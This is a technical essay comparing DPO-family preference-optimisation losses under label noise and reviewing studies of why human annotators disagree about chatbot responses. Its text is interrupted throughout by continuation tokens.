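Part of the difference between DPO and IPO is scale. On nearly even pairs, DPO's margin is four times IPO's, and setting τ to 0.025 would raise IPO's 70/30 margin to 8. Rescaling doesn't remove the difference on lopsided pairs, where DPO's margin keeps growing while IPO's levels off.

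IPO maximises the preference probability directly and doesn't assume that scores exist, which suits the probability reading. But no single value of τ makes its policy reproduce every split in the votes. With a neutral reference model, matching a 70/30 split requires τ = 0.236 and matching a 90/10 split requires τ = 0.182, whereas DPO matches every split at β = 1.

Adjusting τ in IPO can also correct for a constant rate of labelling errors. A flip rate of ε multiplies every preference probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. If careful raters would split 75/25 and a tenth of the labels are reversed, the distance shrinks from 0.25 to 0.2. Lowering τ by a fifth restores the original margin on every pair, whereas no change to β does this in DPO. A developer who picks τ by trial and error may therefore have corrected for a constant flip rate without knowing it.

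Limiting IPO's margin has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that the loss sets the same target for every recorded preference, however much the responses differ. Averaging the labels of similar pairs that share a margin recovers some of the information about how much the responses differ, but a network that memorises its labels loses it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's loss can reach zero while the model still ranks the pair wrongly. At τ = 0.1, this happens whenever the reference model is more than 148 times as likely to generate the recorded loser as the winner.

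The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues, with a small set of possible actions, as evidence that IPO prevents overfitting. The experiment illustrates the mechanism, but it can't show how often real language models memorise their labels.

### Two corrections in opposite directions

If a tenth of the labels are reversed, two well-known changes to DPO use that information differently. Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 technical note. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed robust DPO. Both combine the loss on the recorded label with the loss on its reverse:

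conservative: (1 − ε) · L(recorded) + ε · L(reversed)

robust: [(1 − ε) · L(recorded) − ε · L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO uses label smoothing. At ε = 0.1, it counts a label for A as 0.9 of a vote for A and 0.1 of a vote for B. If 70 percent of labels favor A, A's share becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. At the same ε, robust DPO counts a label for A as 1.125 votes for A and −0.125 for B, so A's share becomes 0.7 × 1.125 − 0.3 × 0.125 = 0.75.

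| Method | Target, ε = 0.1 | Margin at β = 0.1 | Odds of A multiplied by | Target, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 0.66 | 6.63 | 760 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 0.70 | 8.47 | 4,784 | 0.70 |
| Robust DPO | 0.75 | 10.99 | 59,049 | 1 |

When the reference model gives A and B equal probability, models trained with DPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO all produce A more than 99.8 percent of the time. When the reference model makes B 10,000 times as likely as A, the trained model produces A 7 percent of the time with conservative DPO, 32 percent with DPO and 86 percent with robust DPO.

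Robust DPO and conservative DPO move a 70 percent preference in opposite directions, because robust DPO removes the label flips while conservative DPO in effect applies them a second time. If careful raters split 75/25, reversing a tenth of their labels gives 70/30. Robust DPO moves this back to 75/25, and conservative DPO smooths the labels by another tenth, which gives 66/34.

Chowdhury and colleagues explain how smoothing arises from the exact probability of a recorded label for A, which is (1 − ε) · σ(β · M) + ε · σ(−β · M). Training on the logarithm of this probability would put the target at 0.75. The conservative loss instead uses the weighted average of log σ(β · M) and log σ(−β · M). This gives an upper bound on the exact loss, but its minimum is at 0.66.

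If 70 percent is the share of recorded labels, then 0.66 isn't the preference probability, whether or not some of those labels are errors. Smoothing makes more sense for a label that the model can't pool with any others. Suppose, as in the error reading, that one response is right, that raters pick it 90 percent of the time, and that nothing else favours either response. A single label for A then makes it 90 percent likely that A is right, and conservative DPO stops at that estimate, with a margin of 22 at β = 0.1.

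Robust DPO does badly with isolated labels. Chowdhury and colleagues show that its weight on each label equals DPO's weight plus ε / (1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1. DPO's weight approaches zero as the margin grows, but the added term stays constant, so robust DPO keeps increasing the margin at a steady rate and its loss falls without limit. The correction works on average, over many labels that share the same preference. It fits the version of the error reading in which some disagreement is real and a known share of labels is wrong. If no labels are wrong, the correct target is 0.70, and both DPO and robust DPO miss it.

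With an assumed flip rate of ε = 0.3, robust DPO treats a 70/30 split as a unanimous preference for A with 30 percent of the labels flipped. At higher assumed rates, the loss on such a pair has no minimum. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that robust DPO also needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs with clean ones, or 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

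They tested the methods on film reviews. A language model wrote four endings for each opening, a sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and the researchers kept 12,000 pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. They trained on 10,000 of these after reversing 40 percent of the labels at random. The score is the average sentiment of the trained model's reviews after 1,000 steps, with 1 as the most positive:

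| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO, 40% reversed | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO, 40% reversed | 0.83 |
| IPO, 40% reversed | 0.82 |
| Robust DPO, 40% reversed | 0.99 |

The three DPO methods ranked in the order their targets would suggest. Before the flips, the classifier fully determined the label for each pair. Afterwards, 60 percent of labels were right, and the targets were 0.52 for conservative DPO, 0.60 for DPO and 1 for robust DPO. The experiment matches robust DPO's assumptions exactly, because the researchers created a single right answer for each pair and reversed labels at a constant rate. The conservative loss did better than the uncorrected loss when they used it to train a reward model for RLHF, with an average reward of 0.87 against 0.78, so smoothing isn't always harmful.

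They also trained on dialogues from HH-RLHF with ε set to 0.1. For Llama-2-7B, the win rate rose over the starting model's by 39 percent with conservative DPO, 46 percent with DPO and 51 percent with robust DPO. The methods again rank in the same order by win rate as by margin. A lower β would also have widened the margins, so this result isn't good evidence that a tenth of the dataset's labels are wrong.

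### Training on soft labels

If several people have judged a pair, the developer can train on the proportion who preferred each response instead of on a single winner. Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, give the example of a label under which one response is better "at a 70% chance". Putting 0.7 in place of 1 − ε in the conservative loss makes the best margin 8.47 at β = 0.1. Memorising the pair now does no harm, because the label sets the margin at which the model should stop. The same label changes IPO's target to 0.2/τ for that pair only.

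This looks like the ideal method for the probability reading, but Furuta and colleagues argue against it. Their alternative, geometric DPO, multiplies the margin inside the loss by 2p − 1:

L = −ln σ(β · (2p − 1) · M)

The factor is 0.9 for a 95/5 pair, 0.4 for a 70/30 pair and 0 for an even one. Evenly split pairs therefore have no effect on training, whereas under the ordinary soft-label loss they push the model back towards the reference model's odds. On the 70/30 pair, geometric DPO starts with 40 percent of the usual push towards A, and nothing pushes back towards B, so the margin has no upper limit. Furuta and colleagues say that preferences vary between people and that labels should represent this, but their loss uses the 0.7 as a measure of how much to trust the majority, which is closer to treating disagreement as labelling error.

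The argument is that a policy can model preferences accurately and still generate poor text. In a synthetic experiment with 100 possible actions, rewards rose steadily from one end to the other, and the 500,000 training examples clustered around the 20th and 70th actions. The soft-label loss fitted the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy's most likely action had a low reward because such actions were common in the training data. DPO and geometric DPO shifted more probability to high-reward actions, so a model that always picks its most likely output would do better with either of them.

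The experiment turned rewards into policies with β = 1, though. At that setting, the reference distribution strongly influences the policy derived from any accurate reward model, as Xiao and colleagues found. A smaller β would have moved the soft-label policy towards high rewards too, without making the preference estimates less accurate.

Furuta and colleagues report that geometric averaging also improved language models on Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a planning task, with the largest gains when many labels indicated only moderate confidence. Their soft labels came from another language model, PaLM 2-L. A label of 0.7 therefore expresses PaLM 2-L's confidence, and human judges of the same pair might have split 70/30 or 50/50, or all agreed.

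### Deciding label by label

A single flip rate treats the 30 votes for B alike, whether they come from people who like B or from people who misread A. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label its own reliability *w*. If the model's preference probability for the recorded winner is *t*, the probability of the recorded label becomes

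w · t + (1 − w) · (1 − t)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 0.5 makes the label uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. The method first trains with DPO, then alternates between lowering the weights of labels that the model strongly contradicts and retraining with the new weights. A penalty keeps most weights at exactly 1.

Luo and colleagues also prove that, with one label per pair, no such method can reliably detect a flip on a contested pair, even if the true preference probabilities are known. With a 10 percent flip rate, only 7.5 of the 30 votes for B are mistakes, so a method that reversed every vote for B would be wrong three times out of four. Recovering every flip in a dataset of 20,000 pairs requires reward gaps of about 10, or preferences of around 99.995 percent. Reversing individual labels therefore makes sense for pairs like the seasons example, but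 it won't work for most pairs that split 70/30.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, with up to 30 percent of labels reversed at random. A reward model then judged each trained model's responses against those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues (2026), sorts pairs into correct, reversed and tied according to the model's margins. The table gives win rates in percent:

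| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Conservative and robust DPO used the true flip rate, and again one did better than plain DPO and the other did worse. The two methods that work label by label did better with 30 percent of labels reversed than DPO did with the original labels.

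They don't seem to have done so mainly by finding the reversed labels. Reliability-weighted DPO flagged only about 30 percent of them, along with 11 to 13 percent of the other labels, and at most half of its flags were correct. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than chance would predict, and its win rates were just as good. Both methods also improved on DPO when no labels had been deliberately reversed. Perhaps the original labels already contained mistakes. Giving less weight to labels the model disagrees with may also sharpen the majority's preferences, and the reward model acting as judge may favour the result.

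The type of noise mattered greatly in their simulations, where they could measure errors exactly. When flips occurred only on pairs with a preference of 97 percent or more, reliability-weighted DPO flagged 95 percent of them, and 91 percent of its flags were correct. When flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, no method recovered the direction of the preferences well. The angle between the estimated and true directions was 0.59 radians for DPO and 0.57 for reliability-weighted DPO, compared with 0.15 for a fit to corrected labels. Two camps of raters, one of which prefers short answers, would produce errors more like these feature-dependent flips than like random ones.

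The researchers also ran the simulation without flipping any labels. They still drew the labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, as the probability reading assumes. The relative error was 0.162 for DPO, 0.178 for reliability-weighted DPO, and 0.445 for robust DPO, which assumed that some of the labels were wrong.

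## Evidence on where annotator disagreement comes from

A correction for labelling errors helps only if the labels contain errors. Asking the same people about the same pair again can help to show whether they do, because the possible sources of disagreement predict different answers. The table assumes that nobody remembers their earlier choice:

| Source of the 30 votes for B | Same person changes their answer | Two people disagree | Votes for the worse response on an obvious pair |
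|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater has a 70% chance of choosing A | 42% | 42% | Almost none |
| Seventy always choose A, thirty always choose B | 0% | 42% | None, if both camps see it the same way |
| Forty always choose A, sixty are indifferent and guess | 30% | 42% | Almost none |
| Everyone prefers A, but 30% of labels are slips | 42% | 42% | 30% |
| Thirty share a false belief that favours B | 0% | 42% | None, unless the belief applies there too |

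Two people disagree 42 percent of the time in every row, so this rate can't show why they disagree. Retesting the same people distinguishes fixed preferences from changeable ones, and testing them on obvious pairs distinguishes slips from a shared 70 percent probability. Neither test can distinguish a group with its own taste from a group that keeps making the same mistake.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates of disagreement measures how much of the disagreement persists from one occasion to the next. The gap is twice the variance of the raters' individual probabilities of choosing A. It is zero if every rater has the same probability, 12 points if sixty raters are indifferent, and 42 points if the raters form two fixed camps.

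Real pools of raters probably mix several sources of disagreement. In the earlier example of a 75/25 preference and a 10 percent flip rate, people with firm preferences would change their answers 18 percent of the time when asked twice, and two people would disagree 42 percent of the time.

### Do people repeat their own choices?

Few researchers have asked people to judge the same pair of chatbot responses twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared responses written with and without access to personal information about the user. After three days, ten participants judged 75 of their earlier pairs again without seeing their original choices.

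| First choice | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If each person chose the response they favoured with a fixed probability that was the same for every pair, repeating 68 percent of choices would imply a probability of 80 percent. The same calculation gives about 85 percent for choices rated "much better" and 71 percent for those rated "slightly better". People who called a response slightly better therefore behaved much like Thurstone's observer with a 70 percent preference.

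The sample is very small. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate could be between about 57 and 77 percent, and the range is wider because they came from only ten people. The 29 "slightly better" choices are consistent with random selection. The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

Some of the 24 inconsistent judgements may also not be reversals, because the form allowed "about the same". A person who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" would count as inconsistent without ever having preferred the other response. The participants were also judging answers to their own recent questions, so some may have wanted a different answer three days later.

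Fixed preferences alone can't explain these results, since people with fixed preferences who made no mistakes would have repeated all 75 choices. But the study can't show how much of the disagreement between people would persist if they judged the same pairs again. Each participant judged responses to their own questions, so no two people saw the same pair, and the study has no rate of agreement between people to compare with the rate at which they repeated their own choices. Other projects report that two labelers agree about 70 percent of the time, close to the 68 percent of choices repeated here, but their pairs and instructions were different.

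Because the slight preferences were inconsistent, the researchers used only the "much better" pairs to build and test their reward model. It predicted 72.8 percent of those choices, slightly below the 73.9 percent that people repeated. By the ceiling formula for accuracy, that level of self-agreement would allow a model to reach between 73.9 and 84.6 percent.

Studies of other kinds of judgment give mixed results. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Their ratings differed a good deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373 for overall similarity (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). But each annotator's ratings were highly stable when the same pairs were shown again in reverse order after a long delay. Annotators also nearly always recognised identical responses. These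 results match the table's prediction for attentive annotators with different but fixed standards.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports less stability in scores for subjective and objective texts. Two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their second scores correlated more closely with each other (0.678) than with their own first scores. The scores changed most on the texts where the annotators had first disagreed most. The annotators may have been correcting mistakes, but many of the texts were chosen because their first scores were far apart. If large gaps come partly from chance, they tend to shrink on a second measurement even when nobody has learned anything.

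### Ratings that change without a reason

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether annotators have preferences to report. They draw on research on opinion surveys, where people often answer questions they have no view on. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse asked people the same political questions months apart, and on several issues their answers were close to random. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out, and from artifacts of the task, such as an annotator misunderstanding the form.

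Researchers looked for inconsistent scores from the same person in two datasets that use 100-point scales, PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where people score how harmful prompts are. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

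Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The classification depends on their own judgment of whether someone could plausibly care about the content. They treat the greeting as a non-attitude because they can't think of a preference that would produce those scores, and the Kanye answer as a constructed preference because a reader could fairly call it either balanced or evasive. They picked the cases for their inconsistency, so the breakdown doesn't show how common each category is.

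A reliable overall rate is hard to get from the paper. In the main text, 136 of 683 pairs of similar PRISM items (20 percent) had scores at least 15 points apart, but an appendix gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55 percent) for the same similarity threshold. The PluriHarms rate is 36 percent in both places, but it covers seven pairs of prompts, four of which differ in ways that should change the score. For example, one pair matches a question about how a school records grades with a question about what personal details the school keeps.

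The other three pairs are more useful, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the two prompts asked for the same thing in different words:

| Subject of the two prompts | Within 15 points | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 89.0% | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 63.3% | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 58.2% | 24.2% |

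The two Goldman Sachs prompts are the closest to an obvious pair here, since both are plainly harmless and both got an average harm score of 6.2. Only 5 in 100 people gave the two very different scores. If careless answers caused most of the inconsistency, we would expect a rate closer to those in the other two rows. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

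On the reactor prompts, changing the wording moved the average score from 79.6 to 64.7. Random slips would not shift people's scores in one direction. "Ignoring alarms" may sound worse than "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Averaging over more raters doesn't remove such an effect, because the wording shifts many of their scores the same way.

These results don't apply directly to choices between two responses. Someone may score every answer 20 points higher on Tuesday than on Monday and still prefer the same one, so scores can be much less stable than comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues say that stable preferences probably exist for many comparisons, particularly when one response is clearly better.

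### Filtering out inconsistent raters

In Ghafouri and colleagues' most quoted result, removing the less consistent PluriHarms annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful in 18.6 percent of cases. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency differently, by sorting the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and comparing the spread of each person's scores within a theme with the spread of that person's scores in random groups of prompts.

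That measure doesn't involve asking anyone the same question twice. Suppose one person finds all five prompts in a theme dangerous, while another finds two dangerous and three harmless. The second person's scores vary more, but both people may give the same scores if asked again. Some of the people the filter removes could be making finer distinctions than those it keeps.

Annotators in the more consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness rather than random. The gap could also arise if permissive people draw more distinctions between prompts on the same theme and are therefore rated less consistent. In that case, the filter removes raters with different standards and leaves the stricter raters to decide.

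The size of the effect is unclear too. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly draws five annotators per prompt and counts a prompt as harmful if most of them score it above 50. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when the five came from the more consistent half of annotators instead of the full pool, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The 18.6 percent may be based on both counts together, in which case keeping only the more consistent half changed about 11 percent of verdicts. Using a random half would presumably also change some verdicts on evenly divided prompts.

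Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering of this kind improves reward models. They also concede that a person who chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and that training on it can be defensible, which matters for the probability reading. They object to treating people who have no preference, or choices that follow the wording or order of the responses, in the same way.

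If annotators who are indifferent between A and B guess, their votes split evenly and pull the pooled gap towards zero. This accurately reflects their indifference, but the pooled 70 percent then no longer describes the annotators who do have a preference. Wording effects do more damage when training a Bradley-Terry model, because they give it a consistent pattern to learn.

### Would raters withdraw their votes?

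If a rater withdraws a vote after learning what they missed, the vote was an error by their own standards. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a similar test on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label, then judged whether their own and one another's explanations were valid.

Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators was initially 0.35. It rose to 0.50 after they dropped their own labels that they no longer accepted, and to 0.69 after they also judged each other's labels. So some of the original disagreement was error by the annotators' own account. But after the stricter check, the items still had an average of 1.28 accepted labels, so some items had more than one. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so the figures describe hard cases.

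Peer judgment can also remove a minority view that its holder would defend, so the 0.50 is a safer guide to error than the 0.69. Even the first check relies on people recognising their own mistakes, which they may not do well.

To test this, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked fifty participants to pick the better of two chatbot responses and then explain why. For four of each participant's choices, the explanation page showed the rejected response, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants didn't notice 91 percent of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a response that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus, but then praised the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate" when it was shown as their choice.

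Wu concludes that people construct preferences during the task rather than retrieve stable ones. The experiment gives firmer support to a weaker conclusion, that a rater's explanation is poor evidence of why they chose. The explanation page showed only one response, so to notice a swap, a participant had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Someone who forgot could still choose the same response every time they saw the two together. Some participants who didn't report a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

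*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that annotators who agreed with others were more likely to have reread the responses, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between them at least twice. The rereading result suggests that some disagreement comes from careless reading. Going back and forth is hard to reconcile with carelessness and fits a close choice between the responses. Neither finding shows that reading behaviour causes disagreement, since a close pair could make people both hesitate and disagree.

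### What divided pairs have in common

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the pairs themselves in *Diverging Preferences*, the largest study of disagreement in preference data so far. They used MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement, so they obtained the individual annotations and restored those pairs.

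"Diverging Preferences" counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses, but excluded pairs on which every annotator chose a tie or had only a slight preference. Divided pairs made up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. On 11 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 percent in HelpSteer2, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. Guessing between two equally good responses is unlikely to explain these opposing significant preferences.

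Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent:

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request, open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
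| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not annotator error. In two examples from MultiPref, it is hard to see what a correct choice would be. In one, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators compare a 356-word response with a 53-word one. In the other, a user asks for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and annotators choose between two nonsense poems.

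The general picture is probably right, but the 14 and 24 percent aren't the share of wrong labels. The category covers pairs in which a response contains a hallucination, broken output or some other error. An earlier abstract of *Diverging Preferences* calls it "Genuine Errors", which is easy to misread as meaning labelling errors. Some annotators may have missed the error and so labelled the pair wrongly, but others may have noticed it and thought it minor compared with the other response's faults, which is a difference in judgment.

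Labelling errors can also be counted in the other categories. If an annotator skims the 356-word answer about necklaces, misses the useful part and votes for the short one, the pair looks like a disagreement about length. Zhang and colleagues had only the texts and the votes, so they could identify what annotators might have disagreed about but not what each one was thinking. The true share of labelling errors could be higher or lower than the figure in the last row.

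The percentages are also rough. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 divided pairs from each dataset, and three of them then categorised 50 more from each to check that they agreed. Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, which is moderate agreement.

### Reward gaps on divided pairs

If reward models learned how divided people are, they would score two responses closer together when annotators were divided. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on each dataset and found similar score gaps whether annotators were divided or agreed. One model, trained on the annotators' combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 helpfulness scores, rated the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, 1.22 when they were divided, and 1.34 when they had strong opposing preferences.

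They also tested whether a small gap could identify divided pairs. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that the method ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5. Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label rather than only the majority's.

This result doesn't contradict the theorem that Bradley-Terry training recovers preference probabilities, because the theorem assumes enough data and a model that can distinguish the pairs. These models apparently hadn't learned to recognise which pairs people disagree on.

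Chance also explains some of the similarity. Suppose that every pair had a 70/30 preference. Four annotators would be unanimous on 25 percent of pairs and divided on the rest, by chance alone. A perfect reward model would give both groups a gap of 0.847, so its AUROC for telling them apart would be 0.5.

Luck can't be the whole explanation, though, because other models did better. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict both the average opinion of each response and the spread of opinions. These scored 0.615 on MultiPref and up to 0.648 on HelpSteer2, so the texts contain some information about whether people will disagree. Differences in taste could explain this, since a very long answer predictably divides people, but so could errors, since some responses have faults that are predictably easy to miss.

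### What pooling hides

Suppose that 70 of 100 people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, the other 30 rank them C, B, A, and nobody is unsure or careless. A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each by 70/30, although the product rule requires A to beat C 84.5 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit of 64, 64 and 76 percent from the earlier example does not describe the preferences of either group.

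Now suppose that all hundred people rank the responses in the order A, B, C and that 30 percent of labels are mistakes. Every pair again splits 70/30. A researcher with a million anonymous votes on each pair would know that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but not whether the cause is a minority with the opposite preferences or a high error rate.

Knowing which votes came from the same person would help distinguish differing preferences from labelling errors. If 70 percent of annotators rank A, B, C in that order and 30 percent rank them in reverse, each person's three answers fit one of those rankings. If all annotators instead share the ranking A, B, C but err independently on 30 percent of comparisons, only 34 percent give answers that fit it and 3 percent give answers that fit the reverse. Another 21 percent give circular answers, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which nobody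 would give in the first case.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan and colleagues, explains what the pooled scores mean in such cases. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't in the model's input, such as the rater's identity. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training on data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, which here amounts to each response's average chance of beating the others. In the example, A wins 70 percent of its comparisons, B 50 percent and C 30 percent, so the pooled scores rank them in the majority's order.

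The Borda count doesn't always follow the majority. Suppose that 60 people rank the responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Average share of votes | First choice of |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60 people |
| B | 70% | 40 people |
| C | 20% | nobody |

If 60 percent of people prefer A to B and 60 percent prefer A to C, but everyone prefers B to C, then B has the highest average win rate. A Bradley-Terry model trained equally on all three pairs therefore scores B above A. It gives B about a 58 percent chance of beating A, although only 40 percent of people prefer B to A. If the developer deleted C from the data, the model would score A above B, even though everyone thinks C is worse than B.

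Ranking B first may be a good decision, since B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40 people like A least. But the pooled reward describes how a response does, on average, against whichever responses the dataset compares it with, so a developer would be wrong here to read it as "what most people prefer" or as a noisy measurement of the response's true quality.

The votes also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to the other. If 51 people slightly prefer A and 49 would find A useless, the vote is 51/49 for A, even though B is worth more to people on average.

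### Can pairs reveal the groups?

Two results appear to conflict on whether groups of annotators can be identified from votes alone. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of pairs can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that if there are exactly two groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry model, and at least five items, anonymous votes on pairs determine both sets of scores in almost all cases.

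The results are compatible if they rest on different assumptions. Two Bradley-Terry groups are a narrow class of populations, and restricting the answer to that class makes it easier to find. Counting unknowns shows why five items matter. With *n* items, each group has n − 1 free scores, and the size of the groups adds one more unknown, which makes 2n − 1. The votes supply one proportion for each pair:

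| Items | Unknowns | Proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |

With four items there are more unknowns than proportions, so many pairs of groups fit equally well. The theorem also requires exact proportions, which would take an unlimited number of votes. With the usual two responses and one vote per prompt, a model would have to combine prompts and assume that each group has similar tastes across them, for instance that people who like short answers about necklaces also like short answers about tax.

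Even recovering the two groups perfectly wouldn't show whether they reflect different preferences or labelling errors. The formula for a constant flip rate, (1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ), also describes a population in which a share ε of people have exactly the opposite scores to everyone else. If a method finds a group of 10 percent with reversed preferences, that group may be 10 percent of the people, or 10 percent of the labels, flipped by mistake.

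Recording who cast each vote removes this ambiguity, because a camp's votes come from the same people, while slips are scattered across everyone's labels. Recording only the raters' age, politics or education may not be enough. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of text labelling, suggests that much of the variation comes from how particular individuals respond to particular items, more than from annotators' characteristics. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) finds a similar pattern among annotators who judged one another's labels, where some were consistently stricter than others and certain pairs regularly agreed or disagreed. Neither study concerns preferences between chatbot responses, but both suggest that camps may not match demographic groups.

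### Data that would separate the sources

The most useful addition to a preference dataset would be a few hundred pairs that two people judge and that at least one of them judges again later. Researchers could then compare how often two people disagree with how often one person changes their answer. With 400 independent comparisons of each kind, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a shared probability, where the difference is 0, from sixty indifferent raters, where it is 12 points, and easily small enough to detect two fixed camps.

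Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items in a task with 10,000 judgments would add $250 to a $5,000 budget, for 500 extra judgments at 50 cents each. They suggest using 15 to 20 repeats per person and leaving at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, so that people don't simply recall their answer. Twenty repeats measure one person's consistency only to within about 20 percentage points, which is enough to detect someone who answers at random but little else. All 500 repeats together measure the consistency of the annotator pool to within about four percentage points.

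The form should also allow ties, or indifferent people will look like people who changed their minds. Reversing the order of the responses the second time would show whether some people tend to choose the one on the left. Including a few pairs with obvious answers, chosen in advance like golden questions, would give an estimate of how often people make mistakes regardless of the content.

Researchers would still need to examine the raters who choose B twice. If each of a hundred raters has a 70 percent chance of choosing A, about nine will choose B both times by chance, compared with thirty if the raters are split into two groups with fixed preferences. A researcher could show these raters both responses again, point out anything they might have missed, and ask them to choose again. The researcher shouldn't tell them what they chose before, because Wu's participants readily defended choices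 that weren't theirs. On the seasons question, some raters would presumably switch after learning that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January.

Some annotators who stay with B may interpret the question differently from the others. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each would repeat their answer on every retest, so the researcher would have to ask what they took the word to mean, and might then rewrite the instructions instead of counting either vote as a mistake.
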